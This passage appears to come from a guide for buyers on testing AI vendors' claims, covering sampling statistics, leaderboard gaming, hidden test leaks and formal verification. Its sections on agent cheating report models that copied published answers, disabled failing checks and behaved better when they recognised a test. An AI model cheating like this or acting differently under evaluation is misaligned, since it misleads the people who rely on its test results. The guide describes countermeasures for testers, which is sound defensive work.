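The zero-failure rule protects the buyer, but it is very hard on an honest vendor. A product that fails exactly 0.3% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 998 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 0.01%, roughly 28 times lower than the claimed rate.

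A fairer plan allows a few failures. Suppose the buyer sets 100 tasks and accepts the product if it fails no more than two. A product that fails 1% of the time passes about 92% of the time, so a good product has an 8% chance of rejection, called the seller's risk. A product that fails 5% of the time still passes about 12% of the time. This is the buyer's risk, or the false-pass rate for a product that bad. The table gives the chance of passing under this plan and two others.

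| True failure rate | 100 tasks, no failures allowed | 100 tasks, up to two failures | 200 tasks, up to four failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 92% | 95% |
| 2% | 13% | 68% | 63% |
| 3% | 5% | 42% | 28% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 12% | 3% |

Doubling the number of tasks lowers both risks. No plan gives reliable decisions about products between the two levels, so the buyer should choose levels where either decision about such a product would be tolerable.

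In *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, a guide for Pentagon testers, Truett (2013) advises choosing one level of performance that should pass and a lower one that should fail. If a system with a 90% success rate should pass and one with an 80% rate should fail, a test with a 10% risk of failing the first and a 10% risk of passing the second needs 86 trials and allows 12 failures. Raising the failing rate to 85% halves the gap and more than triples the number of trials, to 288.

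Pentagon programs have often set only one number. Truett gives the example of a 90% success requirement, tested in 50 trials with at most two failures allowed. A product that succeeds 95% of the time would still fail this test nearly half the time. He also reports that many Pentagon tests accept risks as high as 20% to save money, and says leaders should know the risk and what it would cost to reduce it.

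### What extraordinary evidence means

A test with 95% confidence does not give a 95% chance that the claim is true, because that also depends on how likely the claim was beforehand. Bayes' rule combines those starting odds with the test's error rates:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance that a sound product passes ÷ false-pass rate)

Suppose the odds are 1 to 1,000 that a vendor's extraordinary claim is true. The vendor's product passes a demonstration that a sound product would pass 95% of the time and a worthless one 20% of the time. Passing multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75, which raises them to 4.75 to 1,000. The probability that the claim is true is still only about 0.5%.

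Suppose a claim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and a true claim would pass the test 95% of the time. If the test's false-pass rate is 1 in 1,000, a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 950 and raises its probability to about 49%. If the false-pass rate is 1 in 10,000, a pass raises the probability to about 90%. "Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence" therefore means that the false-pass rate must be well below the chance that the claim was true before the test.

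If a worthless product fails 5% of tasks, the zero-failure rule requires 135 tasks without a failure for a false-pass rate of 1 in 1,000, and 180 for 1 in 10,000. The stronger test needs only 45 more tasks, but a genuine product would have to fail fewer than about 3 tasks in 10,000 to pass it 95% of the time.

In practice, cheating and leaks often matter more than luck. If there is a 1% chance that the vendor has seen the tasks, a worthless product will pass at least 1% of the time, however many tasks the buyer sets. A pass can then raise the odds that the product works from 1 to 1,000 to at most about 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Beyond a certain point, money is better spent guarding the tasks than writing more of them. For the same reason, two tests with false-pass rates of 1 in 100 are equivalent to one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 only if their false passes are independent.

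The probability needed to justify buying a product depends on how harmful it would be to wrongly accept it or wrongly reject it. Kaur derives the standard of evidence from the ratio of these two harms. At 90%, buying makes sense unless wrongly accepting the product would be more than about nine times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it. At 49%, buying makes sense only if wrongly rejecting the product would be at least slightly more harmful than wrongly accepting it.

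#### Where the starting odds come from

Ideally, the starting odds would come from a record of similar claims. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for a developer whose methods have succeeded on all n earlier products. If the buyer knows nothing else, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90% after eight successes. But the formula assumes that the new product is like the earlier ones, and a developer who makes an extraordinary claim is usually claiming that it is different. The well-known procurement failures cannot supply the odds either, because they include no true claims.

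The probability that a claim is true before the test has to be judged, and a wrong judgment can matter more than the test. The table shows the probability that the claim is true after a pass, for three starting probabilities.

| Chance before the test | After a demonstration (false-pass rate 20%) | After a test (1 in 1,000) | After a test (1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 20% | 98% | 99.8% |
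| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.9% | 9% |

An office that sets the prior probability of a claim at 1 in 100,000 will go on rejecting a true claim after a test that should have settled the matter, which is a danger in a field that moves as fast as AI. No test result can change a prior of zero, because any number multiplied by zero is zero. If an office sets the prior at 1 in 20 because the demonstration was so good, and then also counts the demonstration as new evidence, it counts the same evidence twice.

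*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different ways of assuming total ignorance about a failure rate give conflicting results. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, the best estimate after 299 trials without a failure is 0.33%. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, it is about 0.17%.

Deliberate caution can also backfire. If an office assumes that a new tool fails 1% of the time, because that is the highest rate consistent with 299 clean trials, it will keep an old tool known to fail 0.5% of the time, although the new one is probably better. A sensible office writes down its honest starting odds, with reasons, before the test and checks whether a colleague's odds would lead to a different decision. If they would, it needs a stronger test.

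### What breaks the formulas

All these calculations assume independent trials drawn from the work the product will do. Test items often come in families, such as 25 versions of one question, and a product that gets one right will probably get the others right. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ measures how alike the results within it are. Kaur calculates that with families of 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A set of 299 questions is then equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and a run with no failures supports a claimed failure rate of about 3.4% instead of 1%. The correction is only approximate, but ignoring it always overstates the evidence for the product.

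Asking a model the same question repeatedly causes a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful answer on 4 of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five answers to each prompt. Kaur points out that this result doesn't show how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, which is what a user would want to know. *New Report*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second need a larger margin of error, so one model may be clearly better than another on the test without being clearly better on similar questions, which are what the buyer cares about.

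The mix of tasks matters as much as their number. Suppose a summarizing tool fails on 0.2% of clean articles and 4% of garbled radio transcripts. If 90% of the test items are clean articles and the rest are transcripts, the tool fails on 0.58% of the whole test. An office whose work is 70% transcripts would see a failure rate of nearly 2.9%, about five times as high, and adding test items in the same proportions would not reveal the difference. Existing test cases often don't follow the pattern of real use, according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026). An office can test each type separately and weight the failure rates by each type's share of its logged requests.

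An average can also miss types of failure that have not yet appeared. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a procedure that limits the chance of a new type of failure after release. Testers need a rule for deciding whether a failure is new, which takes some judgment. The procedure suits a buyer who can tolerate known types of failure but not new ones.

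Every result applies only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a worse one, and that the only way to be confident in the fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards. If a vendor updates its model every month, 998 clean trials in January are only indirect evidence about the February version, so the buyer needs a test cheap enough to repeat after each update.

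An average failure rate is almost irrelevant when an enemy chooses the inputs. A product might fail on only one input in a million, but an enemy who finds that input can use it every time. Random trials measure how often ordinary use goes wrong, so testers also need people who search for failures on purpose. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, they count together as one trial. Kaur gives an example in which such a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a product, the odds that the product is safe rise ninefold. To learn those percentages, the buyer would have to try the same campaign on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

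Repeated attempts make even a well-designed test easier to pass by luck. With five attempts on fresh tasks, the product that fails 5% of the time has a 47% chance of passing the 100-task plan at least once. Testing many vendors has the same effect. If 20 worthless products each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A buyer should ask how many attempts came before the advertised result, and retest the winner of any large competition.

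### Claims too strong to test

Some vendors promise failure rates so low that no practical test could confirm them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement common in aviation, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, between failures. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for one failure. They would need 342 years to keep the risks of accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one to a few percent.

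Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough, because the common ones surface early and the rest are rare. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also show that a buyer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Anyone who is confident after such a test that the system will run for a million hours without failure must have been nearly as confident before it.

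A vendor may propose several products that check one another. If three models were each wrong on 1% of tasks, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on the same task only once in a million tasks. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others. Language models trained on much the same text seem even less likely to fail independently.

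Systems that are used rarely but can be tested quickly are exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system used only once a day, which testers can run in a tenth of a second, could meet the one-in-a-billion standard in about 16 months of testing. Many AI tools for analysts are like this, since a computer can run a year's questions overnight. But someone has to mark the answers. A claim of one error in a million needs about 3 million error-free trials, and marking them at five minutes each would take 125 people a full year.

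Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that where measurement is possible, a project that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) shows how mathematically proving part of a program correct leaves fewer cases to sample.

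For most purchases, it is best to avoid needing such reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear plants that did not let designers assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate protection. Similarly, a military buyer can accept a tested error rate of 0.1% and add a human check or a mechanical interlock. The buyer should keep that safeguard even if a vendor promises one error in a billion.

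### Stopping early

For claims that are feasible to test, sequential testing can reduce the number of trials. Testers examine the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough for or against the claim. Abraham Wald developed the method during the Second World War, after the Navy asked how many rounds it had to fire to compare two projectile designs. Thousands of wartime factories used the method for quality control, according to the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*.

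For the buyer who wants to accept a 1% failure rate and reject 5%, the tester updates a ratio after each task. The ratio is the probability of the results so far at a 5% failure rate divided by their probability at 1%. A failure multiplies it by five, and a success reduces it by about 4%. With roughly the same risks as the 100-task plan, the buyer accepts the product if the first 50 tasks all succeed and rejects it if two of the first 21 fail. Each failure that doesn't end the test adds about 39 to the number of successes required. The test takes about 70 tasks on average for a product that fails 1% of the time and about 55 for one that fails 5%. It can run past 100 tasks, so the contract should set a maximum.

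A test plan has to include stopping rules from the start. A tester who applies an ordinary 5% standard at five points during a test, and stops at the first success, has about a 14% chance of accepting a false claim. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by setting a stricter standard at each check. When the method was tried on results from 206 models that interpret images and text, stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 percentage points saved 80% of the cost. That precision is good enough for comparing general ability, but too coarse for checking an error rate of 0.3%. Newer methods, such as the one in *CELEUS* (2026), produce margins of error that stay valid whenever the tester stops.

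A test can also end without an answer. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that needed a success rate of 85%. After 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly have been as low as 78.9%, so the verdict was "inconclusive". A buyer who has to choose between pass and fail will be tempted to treat that verdict as whichever is more convenient. It is better to agree beforehand how many more trials will follow an inconclusive result and who will pay for them.

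## Preventing staged demonstrations and tests tuned to pass

A product can complete every test task correctly and still pass when it should have failed. The test log shows the answers, but it may not show who or what produced them, how many failed attempts came before, or whether the vendor will deliver the same product after signing the contract.

### Hidden people and special builds

The crudest way to fake a demonstration is to have a person do the work, as former associates accused Montgomery of doing. When an AI product runs on the vendor's servers, someone there could write or correct the answers, and the buyer would notice only a short delay. The buyer can rule this out by running the product on a machine the vendor cannot reach. If the vendor offers only a hosted service, an official can send several hundred tasks at once, without notice, and require the answers within minutes. A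 few hidden experts could not write that many answers, though they might still fix the ones that looked hardest. Some honest vendors use human reviewers, which is fine if they say so and will provide the same people, at the same speed and price, after delivery.

A vendor can also submit a different product for testing than the one it sells. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. Its announcement, quoted by Willison, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version". LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena) is a public leaderboard where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had customized the experimental version to appeal to voters and had not released it. Its answers were longer and more heavily formatted, according to The Decoder (2025), and the downloadable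 version ranked 32nd.

Meta had a partial defense, since the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customized versions and Meta had labeled this one "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But Meta did not say that the score belonged to a different model from the free one. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "Results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had also said he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models by then, so he was speaking as an insider who had not taken part in the work.

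Arena has since tightened its leaderboard rules. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Developers may still choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each question. A buyer should treat that prompt as part of the product, because changing it can change the answers.

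### Leaked tasks and selected scores

Even the right product can get a misleading score if its training data included the test. A model that can solve 60% of an office's tasks will score 80% if it has memorized the answers to half the test items. The vendor may not know about this, since developers train models on huge amounts of text that can easily include published test questions.

Training on similar questions can also raise a score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions in the style of the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show that people's votes would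 change as much. The objection is fair as it applies to the leaderboard, but the result is still relevant to the many buyers who test with fixed questions and automatic graders.

Held-out tasks are the main defense, as in the NIST programs that sequester their test data. A buyer can check whether a published score came from memorization by writing new questions as hard as the old ones and comparing the results. The model in the example would get all the memorized questions right but only 60% of the new ones. Held-out tasks become less useful once developers have seen them. Singh and colleagues note that developers who serve their own models receive every question leaderboard visitors ask. A buyer who tests a hosted product also reveals the tasks to whoever hosts it.

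A vendor can also try many versions and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues analyzed two million contests between models and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Picking the best score helps even if the versions are identical. When the researchers submitted the same model under two names, one copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

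Arena replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the margins of error overlapped. That was correct, but a vendor that publishes only its higher scores benefits from the noise. If a vendor submitted 27 identical models, each scored with a 20-point margin of error, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

The two sides disagree about the size of this effect in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives conflicting results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena says they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. Its own estimate is 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

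Arena still allows private variants, but it now marks their scores as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. A buyer can similarly let the vendor choose its best version however it likes, then score that version once on fresh tasks.

### Agents that exploit the scoring

An AI agent, which can run programs and use other tools, may cheat on a test without any help from its vendor. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what testers want to measure and how they built the task. CAISI, the US Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, published examples from its own past tests in December 2025.

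Some agents looked up the answer. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from old competitions, OpenAI's GPT-5 searched the internet for published solutions and copied the secret string that proves success. Other agents satisfied the automatic grader without doing the job. CAISI describes how OpenAI's o4-mini, asked to fix a bug that made a check in a program fail, disabled the check. GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server through a particular flaw but flooded it with random data.

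CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs and 4.8% of its logs from CVE-Bench, the test that includes the server. Both figures are minimums, because its search could miss cases. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found a much higher rate in a study of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. The study's cheating rate is higher than CAISI's partly because it is a share of passes rather than of all logs.

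In that study, the strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but they increased cheating in four models. Asking a product afterwards whether it cheated is also unreliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat and that models did not consistently admit it.

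The better countermeasures are technical. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in hacking tests to software installation and approved websites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. The paper also suggests scoring agents with checks they cannot see. If the visible check of a program uses the number 7, a hidden one might use 12, which would catch a program that just returns the expected answer for 7. People or AI reviewers then read the logs for anything the checks missed.

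Some newer models cheat much less. OpenAI reports that in one of its own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes independent tests by Gray Swan, a safety company, in which the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Many vendors build their products on another company's model, so a buyer should ask which model a product uses and look up that model's record.

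### Models that recognize a test

A low rate of cheating may also mean that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a pseudonymous study from November, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs normally, but in only 7% when the instructions said it was being tested. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. METR (2026) had warned in June that a sharp fall in bad behavior could make it more worried, because models might have learned to avoid detection.

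If a model behaves differently under test, adding more trials does not help, because it can behave well in all of them. The buyer can make the test resemble ordinary work by using the same forms, files and pace, and can add held-out tasks to the daily queue during a trial period. After fielding, graders can mark a random sample of real work by the same standard. If a product scored 95% in the test and scores 80% at work, either the test tasks were unrepresentative or the product behaves differently under test, and the office needs to find out which. A model might still detect some difference between the two settings, so these steps reduce the risk without eliminating it.

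### A chain of custody

Most of these countermeasures require the buyer to know exactly what produced the test results and under what conditions. A record of this is similar to a chain of custody, the record police keep of everyone who has handled a piece of evidence.

Before the product arrives, the office writes down the tasks, the grading standard, the pass mark, the number of attempts and what happens if the product cheats, and gives a sealed copy to someone outside the program. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the rule on cheating can change the result. The model's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR threw out those attempts, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Under a contract that required 40 hours, the model would have failed by the first rule and passed by the other two. METR normally counts cheating as failure,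 but it considered none of these figures robust.

When the vendor delivers the product, the office makes a copy and fingerprints it. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the string, and in practice nobody should be able to make a different file with the same string. The office needs fingerprints of everything that affects the answers, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the surrounding software, the system prompt, the settings and any search index. The office and the vendor both sign the list of fingerprints.

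The office then installs the copy on its own machines. If the vendor will not release the model, the next best choice is a sealed account, which is a separate copy of the service that the vendor agrees not to change, monitor or learn from during the test. The office cannot fingerprint a model it does not hold, so it must rely on the vendor's written record of the version.

Next, technicians cut all outside connections, including the vendor's remote-support link, so that the product can't get hidden help or look up published answers, and the test tasks can't leak. A product that needs to search can use a frozen copy of the documents. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute now requires staff to justify internet access in its tests, after agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in July 2026.

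Staff with no stake in the purchase run the tasks from a script while the vendor's employees stay out of the room. Blind grading, as in the intelligence assistant example, then keeps graders from favoring a source or being swayed by layout, as some people who voted for Llama may have been.

The office keeps every log, including those from runs that crashed or that someone stopped early. The logs should show each instruction, answer and command, with its time. CAISI has several AI reviewers compare runs with the intended solution and flag suspicious ones, then has people check what they find. Old logs can also help show which results are affected by a flaw discovered long after a test. When users of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, discovered that agents could find later fixes in a project's history, they checked the published logs for affected results.

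After delivery, someone fingerprints the fielded version without notice and compares it with the signed list. If the fingerprints match, the files are the ones that passed. A routine update also changes the fingerprint, so a mismatch does not prove fraud, but it should trigger the contract's retesting terms. For a hosted model, the office can only repeat a private set of questions and compare the scores. With 200 questions, that would reveal a large change, but a drop from 90% to 85% could be chance.

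### A fair set-up for the vendor

Vendors can fairly complain that a good product may fail under these precautions. Staff who have never used it may install it badly or write prompts that suit a rival product better. The rules can also be too strict. On CVE-Bench, CAISI had told agents not to look up additional information about a flaw, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code and study it. CAISI rewrote the rule to let agents do this.

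A supervised tuning period addresses most of these complaints. For perhaps five days after installation, the vendor's engineers adjust prompts and settings on the office's machines while a member of the test staff records each change. They use practice tasks drawn from the same request log as the real test, but none of the test items. At the end they run a rehearsal, sign a statement that the product is working properly, and leave. The office then replaces the first set of fingerprints with new ones, and nobody changes anything until the test is over. The rival model should get the same amount of tuning. If the vendor claims general intelligence, the practice tasks must not come from the sealed task families.

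The rehearsal also gives both sides evidence if they later dispute the result. If a product scores 70% in rehearsal and 69% in the test, a bad set-up on the day probably didn't lower its score. If the score falls from 90% to 60%, an expert should check whether the test tasks were harder, the staff made a mistake, or the engineers had tuned the product too closely to the practice tasks. A retest is fair in the first two cases.

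Trade secrets are harder to accommodate. A vendor that will not hand over its model's weights could install an encrypted copy at the office, on a locked machine that neither side can open alone. The office can fingerprint the encrypted file to detect any later changes. Its testers need to see the model's inputs and outputs far more than they need the weights.

The vendor may also want to check the test report for secrets. METR agreed to such a check for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before it was published. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. A government buyer can let the vendor mark trade secrets for removal from copies that circulate more widely, as long as the officials who decide on acceptance read the full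 report.

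## Testing a claim of provable safety

A mathematical proof avoids some of the problems with demonstrations, because a buyer can check it without trusting whoever wrote it. It can also cover every possible input, including rare failures that no practical number of trials would reveal. But a proof applies to a mathematical description of the product, so the buyer has to find out how well that description matches the delivered product and whether the vendor proved anything the mission needs.

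### What a proof about software is

A proof about software starts with a formal model, a mathematical description of how the program behaves. The specification states what the program must or must not do. The assumptions cover everything outside the model, such as the processor working as its manual describes. The derivation is a series of small logical steps from the model and the assumptions to the specification.

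A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a proof follows from the ones before it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and that a checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code. A buyer can therefore accept a proof from a stranger or an AI if the checker accepts it. Olsher's "proof by property" is an argument in prose, so no checker could check it.

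A system can cause harm even when a proof about it is valid. Suppose a drone's weapon-release software must keep strikes away from hospitals. It compares the target's coordinates with a list of hospitals and permits release only if the nearest one is more than 500 meters away. The vendor gives a short, correct proof that, for every target and every list, the software never permits release within 500 meters of a listed hospital.

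A hospital that opened last week is not on the list, so the software can permit a strike on it without violating the theorem. The specification is wrong because it protects only listed hospitals, and the commander wants to protect all of them.

An assumption can also fail. Suppose the list is complete, but the target's coordinates may be wrong by up to e meters. Simple geometry then gives

true distance from the nearest hospital > 500 − e

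An error of 10 meters still leaves at least 490 meters. If an enemy interferes with satellite navigation and shifts the coordinates by 800 meters, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem, though still true, offers no protection.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the software is useful. A version that never permitted release would satisfy it, so the buyer still needs an operational test.

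### A verified kernel and a helicopter

The best-known piece of verified software is seL4, a kernel, the core program that controls what every other program on a computer can reach. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the kernel's proofs, announced in August that it had completed the security proofs for AArch64, a common family of processors. They show that the kernel's code meets its specification and that one application cannot tamper with another or learn its information without permission. The proofs depend on a published list of assumptions, and work on proving that the system starts up correctly had only begun.

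Researchers published the original proof of the kernel in 2009, but extending that work to this processor family still took years. Proofcraft finished the first of the three proofs in April 2024, the second a year later and the third 16 months after that.

The strongest military evidence comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for a British research program, reports that verified components, including seL4, withstood lengthy red-team attacks on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

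This result matters because attackers can violate the assumptions behind a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs took for granted. The HACMS attackers could have looked for similar gaps, so their failure is evidence about the assumptions as well as the code. The strength of that evidence depends on the attackers' skill and access.

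The proofs covered components of the helicopter, so they did not show that the whole aircraft was "provably safe". seL4 keeps programs apart, so that an attacker who takes over a video program, for example, cannot reach the flight controls. One small verified part can therefore give a buyer a lot of protection, which matters because the effort of proving has historically grown steeply with the size of the system.

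### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is harder to verify than a kernel because its behavior comes from learned numbers, and no programmer wrote down what each one is for. Verification tools therefore calculate how much the output can change when the input varies within a stated range.

Suppose a network labels a vehicle as a missile launcher whenever its score is above zero. For one photograph, a tool shows that the score stays between 0.2 and 1.4 if an enemy makes only tiny changes to the pixels, so no such change can hide the launcher. If the tool can show only that the score stays between −0.1 and 1.9, it hasn't yet ruled out a change that hides the launcher, so it divides the range of possible changes into smaller pieces and checks each one.

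*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 such tools on standard problems. The table gives some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN. The tool refutes a claim by finding an input for which the claim is false, and leaves a claim undecided if it runs out of time or cannot reach an answer.

| Networks | Parameters | Claims | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
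|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The collision-avoidance networks show how much the tools have improved. Some of the 186 problems originally took days, and some never finished. Three tools now settle each one within about two minutes. The networks have only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of aircraft, so a proof can cover a wide range of real situations.

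The image classifier is the largest network in the table, but each proof about it covers much less, showing only that limited changes to the pixels of one picture will not alter the classifier's answer. A vendor with proofs for 18 pictures could truthfully advertise "formal verification of a 138-million-parameter network."

Language models are much further out of reach. They are transformers, like the small vision transformers in the table, which had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The winner failed to settle more than a third of the claims about these. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. The sentence filters are tiny networks that classify a language model's output, and the proofs about them do not cover the model itself.

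Making a network verifiable can also reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers whose developer trained them to be provably robust. One classified 84% of ordinary images correctly, and the verifier could guarantee a correct answer despite tiny pixel changes for 66%. For a version trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57% and 35%. A buyer should therefore ask how a verified network performs compared with the best unverified one.

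Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The competition accepts a claim of "proved" unless another tool finds a counterexample. On the small vision transformers, the tenth-placed tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 claims, while the winner reported proving 123. ACT may be better at this problem, but a false "proved" would probably have gone unnoticed because the designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a buyer should ask whether a vendor's verifier produces a checkable proof or only a verdict.

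### What AI-written proofs change

Formal verification used to require years of expert effort, which put it beyond most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a joint project with the company Theorem, in which Claude wrote proofs about the security of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, or nearly 1.5 million per library, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Nobody will read proofs of that length, but this is acceptable as long as a trustworthy checker has accepted them and people have read the statements they prove.

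AI is also reducing the labor needed to build these tools. Claude did most of the work on Vibecheck, the runner-up in the neural network competition, over two months under the direction of two researchers. Vibecheck finished just behind α,β-CROWN, which took years of research to develop, and received no penalties for wrong answers.

A vendor who said five years ago that a proof of some component would cost too much was probably right. Proofs have since become less expensive, so that excuse is much weaker now, and a small company that offers a large proof no longer deserves automatic disbelief.

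Easily produced proofs do not show whether the vendor proved the right thing. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate a software toolkit into formal mathematics and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run does not establish that the code is correct, because the AI also wrote the model and the specification. They say the difficult part is now choosing what to prove and what to assume. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying this. But Ammann, who funds tools to automate proving, also expects trust to rest mainly on specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully.

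Mathematicians have faced the same problem. Lean is a widely used system for writing and checking proofs, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, discusses OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. A sign error led OpenAI to retract three of the papers that didn't. The post finds real value in the Lean code but says that readers should first run some tests if an AI wrote it, and that nobody has yet done so systematically for many of these papers.

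Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* uses seven tiny Lean files to show why the tests matter. All seven give the message "Build completed successfully", although five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and another that 1 is a prime number. One of the tricks fails when a separate checker reruns the proof, and two more show up in a list of the proof's assumptions. The other three pass every automatic check because they change the meaning of a term and then prove a true statement about the new meaning, so only a reader can catch them.

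### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a kernel concerns what happens inside a computer, but a buyer who hears "provably safe AI" will think of what happens outside it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to extend proofs to the outside world, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
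- A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the chance that it will not.

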